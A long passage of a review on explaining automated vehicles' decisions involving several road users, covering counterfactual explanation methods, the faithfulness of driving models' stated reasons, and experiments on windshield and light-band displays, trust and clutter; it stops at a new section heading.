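To collect human explanations for comparison, Gyevnar and colleagues showed 54 people in the United States short animations of driving scenes, seen from directly above. The participants described what the automated car did and explained why. The resulting public dataset, HEADD, contains 1,308 explanations of 14 scenes, each with at least five annotations of its causal content and trustworthiness.

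The researchers picked 25 of the better human explanations for each of CEMA's four test scenes and mixed them with CEMA's. Another 200 people each watched two of the scenes and rated ten explanations per scene from 1 to 5. CEMA's explanations averaged about 3.3, and the human ones scored 0.16 lower, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers did not mark which explanations came from CEMA, people rated the human ones significantly lower.

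The study also measured trust by asking half the participants nine questions about self-driving cars before they saw any explanations, and the other half the same questions afterwards. Trust was 0.11 points higher among those who answered afterwards. Agreement that the cars' decisions are predictable differed most, at 3.33 against 3.10. Agreement that the cars are reliable and always correct was almost the same in both groups, at 2.32 and 2.30. Several participants commented that they would prefer more cautious driving, which an explanation can't provide.

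The trust result can't be credited to CEMA alone, because the participants also read human explanations. The study also didn't test whether participants understood the scenes better. Unlike passengers, they saw every vehicle from above and had time to read without worrying about a ride. The ratings support CEMA's wording, but they don't show whether a passenger could match "vehicle 3" to a car outside the window.

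### A language model that questions a simulator

AXIS starts with a text description of the road, each vehicle's movements and the passenger's question. A language model then chooses a simulator command, which can remove a vehicle, add one, make one behave differently or look up what one was doing. The simulator runs the changed scene, and the language model reads the result and drafts an explanation. This repeats for up to ten rounds, but the model can stop earlier if it judges that it has enough information. The average was about five rounds.

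AXIS can change one road user's behaviour and leave the rest of the scene alone, so it could tell whether the pedestrian or the dog walker caused the decision. But the language model has to choose the right test. AXIS also can't remove the cyclist and the pedestrian together, because each command changes only one road user and each simulation restarts from the original scene. It would have to remove each in turn, find that the car still waits both times, and infer that either one is enough to make the car wait.

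Gyevnár and colleagues tried AXIS with five language models on 22 questions about ten scenes. Another language model, Claude 3.5, evaluated the explanations, with no human participants. It scored how satisfying each explanation was and how well it matched an expert's account. It also used the explanation to try to pick the car's goal and next manoeuvre from four options each. This last test is the most informative because it has right answers. In each table cell, the first figure is for the language model alone and the second is for the same model with AXIS.

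| Language model | Correctness (1 to 5) | Goal picked correctly | Next manoeuvre picked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

Without an explanation, the judge picked the right goal 56 per cent of the time and the right manoeuvre 53 per cent. Some explanations therefore made its predictions worse. Each question accounts for 4.5 percentage points, so the small differences mean little.

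The reported correctness gains are probably too high. For each question, the researchers used the draft from the round the judge scored best on satisfaction and correctness, while the language model alone had only one attempt. A passenger wouldn't have a judge to choose the best draft.

Gyevnár and colleagues also report that the language models in AXIS sometimes settled on an answer too early or relied too heavily on previous drafts. Late in the process, Llama sometimes removed a vehicle that had nothing to do with its earlier tests, then rewrote its explanation around that one result. The judge was also biased, marking explanations down for leaving out exact times and distances that most people wouldn't want.

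In one scene, a passenger would find the automated car's reasoning hard to follow. The car needs to turn right onto a main road, and a building hides the road to its left. A car coming from the right slows to a stop at the junction, although it has priority. The planner infers that this driver wants to turn left and is giving way to a vehicle behind the building, so the automated car waits too. A passenger would ask why the car doesn't turn when there is nobody to give way to, and this is one of the test questions.

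AXIS did not do well here. Averaged over all rounds, correctness fell for four of the five language models (from 4.50 to 3.42 for GPT-4.1) and rose slightly for o4-mini. These averages cover only two questions, but they show no sign that the simulations helped.

The remove-one test could also mislead in this scene. Removing the stopped car also removes the planner's only evidence of the hidden vehicle, so the automated car might pull out, in which case the test would name the stopped car as the cause. That is correct in a sense, but a passenger who saw a frame around that car would think the automated car was waiting for the stopped car to move. A useful explanation has to mention the vehicle that nobody can see, for example "Waiting because the car on the right has stopped, probably for traffic behind the building".

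### Testing groups of road users

Newer methods directly address decisions that several vehicles cause together. In *Self-Supervised Relevance Modelling in Autonomous Driving via Counterfactual Analysis*, Lusvarghi, Gozalvez and Urbano Hidalgo (2026) describe an automated car that wants to turn left while two other cars approach. Removing either car leaves the plan unchanged, so they start from an empty road, add each car alone, and measure how far the planned path moves on average over the next five seconds. This shows that both cars matter. In another example, a car that crosses the automated car's path shifts the plan by 6.1 metres, while a car that stops before the junction does not shift it.

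Adding road users one at a time can also miss a cause. Suppose a parked van blocks the automated car's lane on a narrow street, and an oncoming car fills the other lane. The automated car would steer around the van if the other lane were clear, and would drive straight on if only the oncoming car were there. It stops because both are there, but the oncoming car scores zero because adding it alone doesn't change the plan. The remove-one test works here, because taking away either vehicle lets the automated car continue.

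Yaacov, Elimelech and colleagues (2026), in *Sufficient and Necessary Causal Explanations for the Analysis of Autonomous Systems*, offer definitions that cover both situations. A sufficient explanation is a smallest group of objects that produces the outcome with everything else removed. A necessary explanation is a smallest group whose removal prevents the outcome. They developed these definitions to analyse crashes, but they also fit a car that has stopped:

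| Scene | Sufficient to stop the car | Necessary to remove before it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist and pedestrian both crossing | Either one | Both |
| Parked van and oncoming car | Both together | Either one |

The right explanation depends on what the passenger wants to know. "The pedestrian is crossing" is enough to justify the wait at the junction. If the passenger asks what has to happen before the car can go, the answer must also include the cyclist.

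Yaacov and colleagues also rank objects by responsibility, which is 1 divided by the size of the smallest necessary group that contains the object. The cyclist and the pedestrian would each score ½, and the van and the oncoming car would each score 1. A display could use these scores to choose which objects to highlight.

Neither method yet handles road users who react to each other. The obstacles in Yaacov and colleagues' tests stand still, and Lusvarghi and colleagues leave mutual influence to future work. Their method also doesn't count a road user who has given way as a cause. If the automated car turns because the cyclist and the pedestrian have both stopped, the method would identify no one as a cause of the turn.

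### The time that simulations take

Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware, an open-source driving system, needs about 160 milliseconds to plan a new path. Testing 30 road users one after another would take 4.8 seconds, longer than the left turn at the junction. Testing all 63 combinations of six road users would take about 10 seconds. A car could run some of these tests in parallel, but it also needs its computers for driving.

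Their solution is to run the simulations in advance and train a fast model on the results. The model estimates each road user's effect in 0.9 milliseconds, so 30 road users take 27 milliseconds. The typical error is half a metre, on a scale from 0 to about 10 metres. So far the model covers only cars at a single junction without traffic lights.

Searching for groups takes much longer. With 15 to 19 obstacles on a track, Yaacov and colleagues needed between 52 and 2,305 simulation runs to find a necessary explanation, even with responsibility scores to guide the search. In a related experiment, a search limited to 400 runs took at least seven minutes. That is acceptable for an engineer investigating a crash, and perhaps for a passenger who asks for an explanation after the ride, but it is too slow for a windshield display.

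### Whether the reason is the planner's own

An explanation is faithful if it gives the reason that actually produced the decision. XAVI has an advantage here because it reads the planner's own records, but Gyevnar and colleagues say they can't claim complete faithfulness without a formal proof, since XAVI leaves out some steps of the planner's search. CEMA uses fixed grammatical rules to turn its ranked causes into sentences, partly because a neural text generator might invent details. AXIS has that risk because it uses a language model to write the explanation.

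Producing a plausible reason is easier than finding the real one. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a taxi in which a separate language model explains why the vehicle isn't doing what the passenger asked. The language model receives a summary of the surroundings, picks the most safety-relevant factor nearby and describes it in a reassuring tone. With one pedestrian in front of the car, the explanation will usually be right. At the junction, it might name the pedestrian when the car is actually waiting for the cyclist, and the passenger could not tell.

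End-to-end planners make faithfulness harder to establish. An end-to-end planner is a single neural network that turns camera images into a path, without separate stages for detection, prediction and planning, so it keeps no search records for a program like XAVI to read. Programs can still test it from outside by changing the scene and observing how it responds, as Yaacov and colleagues did with neural networks that steer simulated cars. But the simulator has to produce realistic camera images of every changed scene, or the network may react to flaws in the images.

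Some of these networks, known as vision-language-action models, output a written reason along with the path. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that the reason may not have caused the path and can even contradict it, for example when the reason is that the vehicle is yielding to a pedestrian but the path does not yield.

Whether a model's written reasons affect its driving seems to depend on the model. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called VLADriveBench, the reasoning of one driving model, Alpamayo 1.5, shapes its actions, while that of another, ORION, has no effect on them. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) tests driving models with questions about imagined changes to a scene. In one question, a parked truck drifts half a lane towards the centre line, and the model has to say whether it could keep going without adjusting its steering and then predict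 its own path. A model that answers no but predicts a straight path contradicts itself. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) masked objects in driving scenes. People changed their decisions only when the masked object was a cause, but the models changed theirs about equally often whether it was a cause or not. A display therefore shouldn't present a model's written reason as the cause of its driving without a separate check.

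Checking whether a model's stated reason is faithful is also harder with several road users. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object that a model selected in its reasoning and examines how its reasoning and path change. If a model's stated reason for waiting is a cyclist, but a pedestrian is also in the way, removing the cyclist should leave the path unchanged. A faithful reason could therefore look unfaithful unless the test removes both road users.

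Other researchers are trying to link a model's stated reasoning to its driving during training. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) trains a planner on about 100,000 driving scenes and rewards it both for accurate paths and for reasoning that a separate model judges to be faithful. *DriveFoundry* (2026) presents a model that states the key factors and its decision as well as producing a path. Its sideways decisions, such as lane changes, matched human labels in 72.1 per cent of 1,000 hand-labelled moments, less often than its decisions about speed did. Even without giving reasons, a display that announced those sideways decisions would contradict the human label in more than a quarter of cases.

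## Experiments on showing what the vehicle detects, predicts and plans

Explanation programs find the cause of a decision and put it into words. In most display experiments, researchers have instead drawn what the software detects, predicts or plans over the view of the road and left people to work out the reasons themselves. A vehicle would not need an explanation program if these simpler displays were enough to make a decision about several road users understandable.

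In several simulator experiments, graphics showing what the vehicle detects, predicts or plans raised trust and situation awareness. But in an experiment that used a video of a busy street, showing the vehicle's predictions made the ride more demanding to watch and no easier to understand.

### One busy street with eight displays

Colley, Rädler and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Scene Detection, Scene Prediction, and Maneuver Planning Visualizations on Trust*, tested the three stages of driving software separately. They filmed a ride through the centre of Ulm, in Germany, from the passenger seat. People walk beside the street, some of them cross in front of the car, and at the end a parked vehicle pulls out into traffic. The researchers then added up to three layers of graphics to imitate an augmented-reality windshield display:

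- The detection layer coloured pedestrians and cyclists red, other vehicles blue and signposts yellow.
- The prediction layer put a circle above each pedestrian and cyclist. Dark blue meant that the person would cross, light blue that they would stay on the pavement, and yellow that the software couldn't tell. Rows of arrows showed where other vehicles would go, in blue for certain predictions and pink for uncertain ones.
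- The planning layer showed the car's own path with the same kind of arrows.

Each layer could be on or off, which gave eight versions of the video, including one without graphics. The researchers showed one version to each of 216 people in the United States, about 27 per version. They asked everyone to imagine that the car was automated and that they were riding in it. To measure the effect of a layer, they compared the four versions that included it with the four that didn't.

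The prediction layer had the clearest effects:

| Average rating | Without predictions | With predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (1 to 20) | 9.89 | 12.40 |
| Too many graphics (1 to 7) | 2.53 | 4.16 |
| Graphics unnecessarily complex (1 to 5) | 1.90 | 2.89 |
| Car recognises all pedestrians (1 to 7) | 5.65 | 4.51 |
| Car recognises all vehicles (1 to 7) | 5.73 | 5.02 |
| Quality of the steering (1 to 7) | 5.99 | 5.64 |

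All these differences are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. Workload increased by about half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's ratings spread), which researchers usually call a medium effect. Clutter increased by about 0.9 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

This extra effort brought no significant gain in understanding. People who saw predictions gave similar ratings to statements such as "I was able to understand why things happened", and they were no surer what the car would do next. One possible reason, which the experiment did not test, is that the circles and arrows showed a separate prediction for each road user. As at the junction, separate predictions can't show that one person's action depends on another's. The experiment also measured only how well people felt they understood the car, not whether they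 were right.

The car drove identically in every version, yet people rated its steering worse when they saw predictions. They also thought it recognised fewer pedestrians, although a circle above a pedestrian indicates that the software has detected them. Colley and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one ability spreads to others. They also suggest that the circles made viewers compare the software's guess about each pedestrian with their own. On a street full of pedestrians, making so many comparisons could explain the extra workload.

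One result suggests that layers may support each other. Showing the planned path made the reasons for the car's behaviour less clear to participants when detections were absent, but clearer when detections were also shown. This makes sense because a path shows where the car will go but not whom it is avoiding. But the evidence is weak, because three layers allow seven effects (three for single layers, three for pairs and one for all three) on each of more than 20 ratings. With at least 140 possible effects, chance alone would produce about seven significant results. The results for workload, clutter and trust are much stronger.

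### Lower trust with the planned path

People who saw the planned path trusted the car less, averaging 3.11 out of 5 compared with 3.54 for those who didn't. A later paper from the same research group, *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), cites the experiment as finding that the planned path increased trust, which contradicts the averages in the original paper.

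Colley and colleagues regard the drop as a possible benefit. They argue that people who saw no graphics trusted a car they knew little about, and that the graphics corrected this overtrust by exposing the software's mistakes. This is plausible for the detections and the circles above pedestrians, which came from real neural networks. The colouring flickered, and some predictions were wrong.

The planned path was the layer that significantly lowered trust, but it could not have done so by exposing a real planner's errors, because the researchers drew it by hand in video-editing software. People may have disliked the drawing or found that it didn't match the car's movement. The car drove equally well in every version, so the experiment can't show whether the graphics helped people calibrate their trust.

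The researchers also drew the arrows for other vehicles by hand, using each vehicle's speed and previous path. The experiment therefore tested hand-drawn vehicle predictions alongside real but faulty pedestrian predictions. Better predictions might have lowered workload, because viewers would have had fewer mistakes to make sense of. The participants were also young, with an average age of 26, and about three-quarters were women.

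The main limitation for multi-vehicle interactions is that Colley and colleagues showed every participant the same street, without varying the number of road users. The experiment therefore can't show whether predictions are demanding in themselves, even with a single circle above one pedestrian, or only when there are many of them.

Colley and colleagues nevertheless recommend offering all three layers and letting users turn each one off. They report no significant negative impact of displaying additional information. That is true for workload and trust when individual versions are compared, but with about 27 people per version, these comparisons could easily miss an effect. When four versions were pooled on each side of the comparison, workload was significantly higher with predictions and trust was significantly lower with the planned path.

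### Experiments in which graphics helped

The best evidence that windshield graphics can help comes from a simulator experiment that tested people's knowledge of the scene. In *Catch My Drift*, Lindemann, Lee and Rigoll (2018) took 32 people on four automated drives of about three minutes each. Each person rode with and without the graphics, in clear weather and in fog that limited the view to about 50 metres. The drives included a child running into the road, a car pulling out of a parking space and other drivers ignoring the right of way.

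The display outlined possible hazards in yellow and immediate ones in red. At junctions, red arrows on the road showed where traffic was coming from, with more arrowheads for closer cars. A bar across the lane marked where the car would stop after braking hard, and a coloured cube above another vehicle showed whether it was behaving safely. Fixed panels added information such as who had priority.

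At set points the researchers paused the drive, blacked out the picture and asked questions such as why the car had just slowed down. The average scores, as a share of the available points, were:

| Weather | Without the graphics | With the graphics |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Fog | 0.39 | 0.65 |

People also felt safer, less stressed and more trusting with the graphics. In fog, trust rose from 4.12 to 5.38 out of 7. Scores fell in fog by 0.05 with the graphics and by 0.10 without them, but this difference could be due to chance, so it is unclear whether the graphics reduced the effect of fog.

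Part of the gain came from questions that the display nearly answered. For example, one question was which directions other cars were entering a junction from, and the red arrows showed this. About half the questions tested what people had perceived, and only a quarter tested whether they understood the situation. Lindemann and colleagues had too few questions to score the two kinds separately, so the improvement in understanding could be much smaller than the overall gain.

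The experiment also shows that self-ratings can be a poor measure of understanding. Without the graphics, people who felt better informed tended to score higher on the test, but with the graphics, the overall self-rating had no significant correlation with the score. The display made people feel better informed whether or not they had followed the scene well.

Colley's group found gains in trust from very different displays. Colley, Krauß and colleagues (2021), in *How Should Automated Vehicles Communicate Critical Situations?*, gave 20 people five rides in virtual reality, during which a child, a blind person and a dog unexpectedly crossed the road. One ride had no display. The other four had:

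- a head-up display with a warning triangle and text such as "Vehicle brakes, child on street";
- an augmented-reality ring around the person or animal, with the same text;
- a light band that flashed in their direction;
- a priority display that coloured nearby road users throughout the ride, from yellow to red, and added the text when somebody crossed.

Average trust was 3.80 without a display and between 5.41 and 5.69 with one. The four displays did not differ significantly in trust or perceived safety, but participants found the car's intention harder to understand with the light band, which had no text, than with the others. The text named the one road user that had caused the braking, so participants did not have to work out which of several road users was the cause.

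The priority display was the only one that marked many road users at once, and participants liked it least of the four. It also had the highest average workload, at 6.80 out of 20, compared with 4.00 or less for the others. Only the difference from the head-up display was statistically significant. The priority display's colours depended on a road user's type and distance, not on how much that road user affected the automated vehicle's decision. A pedestrian standing safely on the pavement could therefore have a higher priority than a car forcing the automated vehicle to wait.

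In an earlier experiment, reported in *Supporting Trust in Autonomous Driving* (2017), Haeuslschmid, von Buelow and colleagues had 30 people sit in a real car and watch videos of city driving. A head-up display showed either a miniature world with the car and its surroundings, an animated chauffeur or just the car's indicators. The miniature world and the chauffeur responded to the same events. When something came close, for example, the miniature world showed a sensor symbol and the chauffeur looked towards the object.

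The researchers expected the chauffeur to raise trust more, because people are used to trusting human drivers. Instead, the miniature world raised it most, and the chauffeur did not differ significantly from the indicators. This may be because a glance shows only a rough direction, while a miniature world shows where things are. When several road users were in the same direction, a viewer could not tell which one the chauffeur was looking at.

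### Why the results differ

The quality of the graphics seems to matter. *Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested semantic segmentation, in which software assigns every point in a picture to a class such as "pedestrian" or "vehicle". Two sets of videos showed road users and signposts coloured by class. The colouring was perfect in the animated city but flickered in the real footage of Ulm, where a neural network produced it.

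Self-rated situation awareness rose in both experiments, from 16.25 to 19.56 in the animation and from 16.61 to 21.02 in the real video. Trust rose in the animation, narrowly missing statistical significance, but did not change in the real video. One participant wrote that the graphics "made me realize, how bad the recognition still works". Flicker may not be the only cause of the difference in trust, because the two experiments had different participants and the real street was busier.

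The following table shows the trust results from each experiment. The experiments used different questionnaires, so only figures in the same row are comparable. The last row compares the four versions of the 2022 video that omitted the planned path with the four that showed it. Most versions in both groups showed other layers.

| Experiment | Setting | Trust without the display or layer | Trust with it |
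|---|---|---|---|
| Lindemann and colleagues, 2018, clear weather | Simulator | 4.62 | 5.53 |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, critical situations | Virtual reality | 3.80 | 5.41 to 5.69 |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, segmentation | Animated video | 4.29 | 5.17 |
| Colley and colleagues, 2021, segmentation | Real video | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Colley and colleagues, 2022, planned path off or on | Real video | 3.54 | 3.11 |

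The scenes also differ in whether one road user determined the car's decision, which matters for multi-vehicle interactions. In the virtual-reality rides, one person or animal caused each stop. Many of the hazards in the 2018 simulator were similar, with other pedestrians and cars present mainly as distractions. Marking that one road user, such as a child in the road, therefore explains almost all of the car's decision. In the 2022 video, people walked along the street throughout the ride, and the graphics marked both those who influenced the car and those who didn't. The results fit the idea that graphics work better when one road user determines the decision, but the scenes differed in too many other ways to prove it.

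How much a display helps may also depend on whether the car surprises its passengers. Hard braking for no visible reason is frightening, and almost any display that gives a reason should help. Passengers have fewer questions when the car drives calmly through a city. In the 2022 experiment, people who saw no graphics already rated the car highly, which left little room for improvement.

The design of the experiments probably widened the gap. In the 2018 experiment and both 2021 ones, each participant saw rides with and without graphics, so they could compare the two and may have guessed which the researchers hoped they would prefer. In the virtual-reality experiment, the instructions even stated when a ride would have no display. In 2022, each participant saw only one version. This may explain why the graphics seemed less impressive, but it can't explain why showing the planned path lowered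 trust.

Showing predictions isn't always harmful. Colley and colleagues note that displaying pedestrians' intentions in augmented reality increased trust in their earlier virtual-reality experiment. They used similar circles in the 2022 video, but the predictions were less reliable and the other layers could appear at the same time. All these experiments lack the motion and danger of a real ride, which only road tests can provide.

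### Visual clutter

Graphics cause clutter when they cover the road or each other, or compete for the viewer's attention. In the 2022 experiment, participants rated clutter by how much they agreed that there were too many graphics. This rating measured annoyance more than harm, because the experiment did not test whether the graphics made people overlook something.

Before building their display, Lindemann and colleagues surveyed 51 people. Most said that more information would make them feel safer, but they were unwilling to give up their view of the road for it. After the simulator drives, 22 per cent of participants felt that the graphics blocked their view to some extent, and participants disagreed about whether the display distracted them from watching the road.

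Designers have mostly dealt with clutter by showing less. Haeuslschmid and colleagues limited their displays to important events that affected safety. Lindemann and colleagues made most graphics appear only when they were relevant and temporarily hid others when a hazard became urgent. This should work when one hazard matters far more than everything else, but less well at the junction, where the turn depends on three people.

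Putting the graphics on a separate screen doesn't necessarily help. Using the animated segmentation videos, Colley and colleagues compared windshield graphics with a tablet in the centre of the dashboard. The tablet caused a higher workload. Colouring signposts as well as moving road users made the tablet less usable but the windshield display more usable. The researchers attribute this to tablet users having to match every extra object on the screen to an object outside.

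### Displays of uncertainty

Some displays show how confident the software is, and these had conflicting effects on trust in the research that Colley and colleagues review. In a 2013 study by Beller, Heesen and Vollrath, a simple face-like symbol that appeared when the automation reached its limits raised both trust and situation awareness. In another 2013 study, by Helldin and colleagues, trust was lower when bars showed the car's ability to keep driving itself.

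Drivers took control sooner in both studies, which is the more important result for those supervising the vehicle. Lower trust is also the right response when the software is unsure.

A single symbol or bar also doesn't show where the uncertainty comes from. At the junction, low confidence could come from predicting whether the cyclist will stop or from detecting the pedestrian. In the 2022 video, yellow circles and pink arrows solved this by marking each uncertain prediction separately, but they added more graphics to the busiest parts of the scene.

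### Drivers supervising a system that fails silently

Graphics that expose the vehicle's mistakes are most valuable to a supervising driver, who can act on them, and may help passengers less. *Transparency Communication in Autonomous Driving through Uni- and Multimodal Feedback Modalities* (Schneider, 2025) reports three experiments in which first-time passengers benefited from seeing or hearing what the vehicle perceived and intended. In a fourth experiment, such information had limits when the vehicle failed in a way that wasn't dangerous.

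A silent failure is one in which the system misses a hazard and gives no warning. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether windshield graphics help drivers notice such failures. They put 48 experienced drivers in a moving simulator of a Level 2 car, which they had to supervise constantly. Each driver had one of four displays, so 12 drivers used each:

- no graphics;
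- boxes and labels on everything the system had detected;
- a green line showing the planned path for the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for stopping;
- both the boxes and the planned path.

Half the drivers drove by day and half by night. Each faced six failures. Three involved a hazard in plain view, such as a pedestrian crossing against a red light, and three involved a hazard that was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind a parked car.

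During a failure, the hazard had no box, the planned path ran straight into it, or both happened. The car gave no alarm, so drivers with the boxes had to notice that one was missing, and drivers with the planned path had to notice that the green line led towards a person. Everyone had practised with one such failure before the drive, so they knew the system could miss things.

Drivers intervened in 186 of the 218 events that Wang and colleagues count, and did not intervene in the other 32. Six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events, so the count leaves out 70. The display had no significant direct effect on whether drivers intervened or how early they did so. The researchers calculated that the study had only a 43 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, so this result doesn't show that the displays are useless.

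Visibility had a larger effect. Drivers intervened less often at night and when the hazard was hidden at first. When they did intervene, they acted 0.6 seconds later at night and about a second later for hidden hazards. The average intervention came 1.1 seconds before the end of the event. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 metres in that time, little more than the 12 metres it needs to stop with hard braking. Wang and colleagues counted an intervention as successful as soon as the driver braked or steered enough, so some of these successes might have been crashes on a real road.

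The displays did change how drivers felt. Compared with drivers who had no graphics, the differences were:

| Display | Self-rated situation awareness | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes | 0.61 higher | No significant difference |
| Planned path | No significant difference | 15.5 higher |
| Boxes and planned path | No significant difference | 20.8 higher |

The awareness scale went up to 7, and trust ratings ranged from 0 to 91. Seeing the planned path made these drivers trust the system more, which is worrying because they were supervising a system that had just missed a hazard, and the path itself could run into a pedestrian. Trust also seems poorly calibrated in the 2022 experiment, where passengers trusted a car less when they saw its planned path, even though it drove without incident.

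Adding the planned path also appears to have removed most of the boxes' benefit. Drivers who saw both rated their awareness 0.45 points lower than drivers who saw only the boxes. Wang and colleagues suggest that the extra graphics overloaded drivers or interfered with each other. Unlike a passenger, who can ignore a crowded display, a supervising driver has to search it for mistakes.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether the displays helped indirectly, by raising drivers' awareness. They used path analysis, a statistical method that separates this indirect effect from a display's remaining effect. All three displays were linked to higher awareness, and drivers with higher awareness intervened more often. The indirect effect was largest for the boxes. However, drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they already knew whether they had intervened. Someone who had just avoided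 a crash may have felt more aware because of it, so the intervention may have raised the rating.

Noticing that a box is missing should also be harder with several road users. A driver can easily see that a lone pedestrian has no box, but if eight pedestrians are in view and seven have boxes, the driver has to check each of them, possibly in about a second. Wang and colleagues did not vary the number of road users, so the size of this effect is unknown.

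The check works only if the display marks everyone the system has detected, so removing markers to reduce clutter for a passenger can make the display worse for a supervising driver.

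## Experiments on how many road users to show

Marking fewer road users on a display could help a passenger find the one the vehicle is waiting for, but few experiments have varied how many are marked. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center ran the most direct ones. They tested light bands in shared space, where streets have no marked priority and drivers, cyclists and pedestrians must work out who goes first.

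### Light bands with several road users

Wilbrink and Schieben began with simpler scenes. In *Reflecting the automated vehicle's perception and intention*, 33 people experienced an automated left turn in virtual reality, during which the vehicle had to account for either a pedestrian or another vehicle. One light design showed what the vehicle had detected, and another showed what it intended to do. Both designs raised trust and usability compared with a baseline.

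In *The More the Better?*, Wilbrink and Oehl (2022) studied interactions with several road users at once. They showed 125 participants online videos of a shared space from the passenger's position, with light-band designs that differed in the amount and arrangement of information. Participants preferred the designs that showed the most information at once. When a design prioritised some of the information, participants felt more uncertain about whether the vehicle was communicating safely with the people around it. Wilbrink and Oehl did not simply recommend showing everything, because of the risk of clutter.

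A year later, the same researchers reported a result that seems to conflict with their earlier one. In *Human-Machine Interface Communication Strategies of a Highly Automated Vehicle*, Oehl and Wilbrink (2023) showed 154 participants videos in which the vehicle had to consider three road users, two nearby and one further off. Each participant saw rides with no light band, with a band that showed only the automation's status, and with a band that also lit up for detected road users. This last band showed all three road users to one group and only the two nearest to the other.

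Uncertainty was lowest with the band that showed detected road users. It was lower than with the band that showed only the automation's status, so the benefit must have come from the information about road users and not just from having lights in the cabin. But showing all three road users was no better than showing two.

Oehl and Wilbrink conclude that it was "sufficient to communicate only the nearest" road user. Their experiment can't support this, because no version showed just one. A shorter account of the same experiment, *Do I really have to know everything?* (2023), correctly describes the comparison as between all the road users and the two near the vehicle.

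### Whether the two results conflict

The experiments tested different things. In 2022, people rated a range of designs, so they could see what a sparser design left out. In 2023, each person saw only one way of showing several road users, so someone who saw two lights had no three-light version to compare it with and may not have noticed that one was missing. People can want more information when they are offered it, yet feel no worse without it if they never learn it was available.

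The road user left out in the 2023 experiment was also the most distant of the three. Both results could be right, because passengers may want to see everyone close to them and care less about those farther away.

As with the 2021 priority display, though, distance is a poor guide to which road users affect the car's decision. Suppose an automated car is about to cross a shared space. Two pedestrians stand chatting five metres away, and a cyclist 20 metres away is approaching at 5 metres per second. The car waits because the cyclist will reach its path in four seconds. A band that lights up for the two nearest road users would point to the pedestrians, who don't affect the decision. The counterfactual tests described earlier could select the cyclist instead, but the German experiments did not compare selecting road users by distance with selecting them by their influence on the decision.

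Even for distance, the 2023 result is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the two groups had 77 people each and the researchers compared one average rating per group, they had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations. They would have missed a difference of 0.3 standard deviations slightly more than half the time. Even if the groups' averages were identical, the true difference could plausibly have been as large as a third of a standard deviation in either direction. To show that two lights are as good as three, researchers would have to decide in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, then rule out anything larger.

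The light band may also have hidden a difference between the versions. For example, a pedestrian 8 metres ahead and 2 metres to the left is about 14 degrees left of straight ahead, as is a cyclist 25 metres ahead and 6 metres to the left. Both light the same part of the band, so a version that shows both can look the same as one that shows only the pedestrian. On a windshield display that puts a frame around each road user, the cyclist's missing frame would be obvious. A result from a light band therefore shouldn't be applied to displays that show each road user separately.

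Where the directions do differ, a passenger who sees a cyclist on the right but no light there may conclude that the vehicle hasn't detected the cyclist. This could explain why prioritising raised uncertainty in 2022. One compromise would be to show a faint light for everyone detected and a bright one for whoever the vehicle is waiting for. This would keep the reassurance and still show why the vehicle is waiting, but passengers would have to learn what the brightness means.

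### What ratings of uncertainty can prove

*Using an internal 360° LED-Band in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Schult, 2022), a master's thesis supervised within the same research programme, appears to describe the 154-person experiment. In the thesis, "uncertainty" covered how critical the situation felt, how certain people were that the vehicle would react appropriately, and how well they could understand and predict it. Showing detected road users improved all four. A child in the scene made the situation feel more critical, but the design of the display mattered more than who was in the road.

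These ratings measure how people felt, and a passenger who wrongly thinks the car is waiting for the two chatting pedestrians may still feel certain. In a shared space, where nobody has priority, passengers may mainly want to know whether the vehicle has noticed everyone. A light can show that, but not whom the vehicle is waiting for or whether it would move off if one person left. Researchers could have checked whether passengers understood these things by pausing the video and asking them.

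Schult also reports an experiment with 106 people on when the light for a road user should come on. Turning it on as soon as the road user was visible reduced uncertainty more than turning it on later. But lights that come on earlier stay on longer, so more are on at once. If a new road user appears every two seconds, an average of five lights are on at once when each stays on for ten seconds, compared with two when each stays on for four. A designer who turns lights on early therefore has more reason to leave some road users out.

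### Busier scenes and different viewers

The right amount of information may depend on the street and on the viewer. In *Little Road Driving HUD* (2021), Rebecca Currano and colleagues examined simpler and more complex augmented-reality head-up displays in calmer and busier driving scenes. In *OptiCarVis* (2025), Jansen, Colley and colleagues report that the effect of these displays on situation awareness depended on the complexity of the scene and on people's driving styles, which they take as a reason to personalise displays.

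An average across scenes can hide such a pattern. If a detailed display raised awareness by ten points on a quiet street and lowered it by ten on a crowded one, the average effect would be zero, even though the choice of display matters on both streets. Driving style is hard to use for choosing a passenger's display, because some passengers have never driven and a taxi has little information about how the others drive.

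In *Building Trust in Autonomous Vehicles*, Morra, Lamberti and colleagues (2020) used a virtual-reality driving simulator to test a head-up display with cues about what the vehicle sensed and planned. A complete picture of the surroundings increased cognitive load but made the ride less stressful, and people who had seen the more informative display were more willing to try a real automated vehicle. This fits the preference for full information in the 2022 light-band experiment. A higher workload rating is therefore not enough reason to reject a passenger display, since passengers may gladly make some effort to monitor the traffic.

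### How a computer tunes a display to one person

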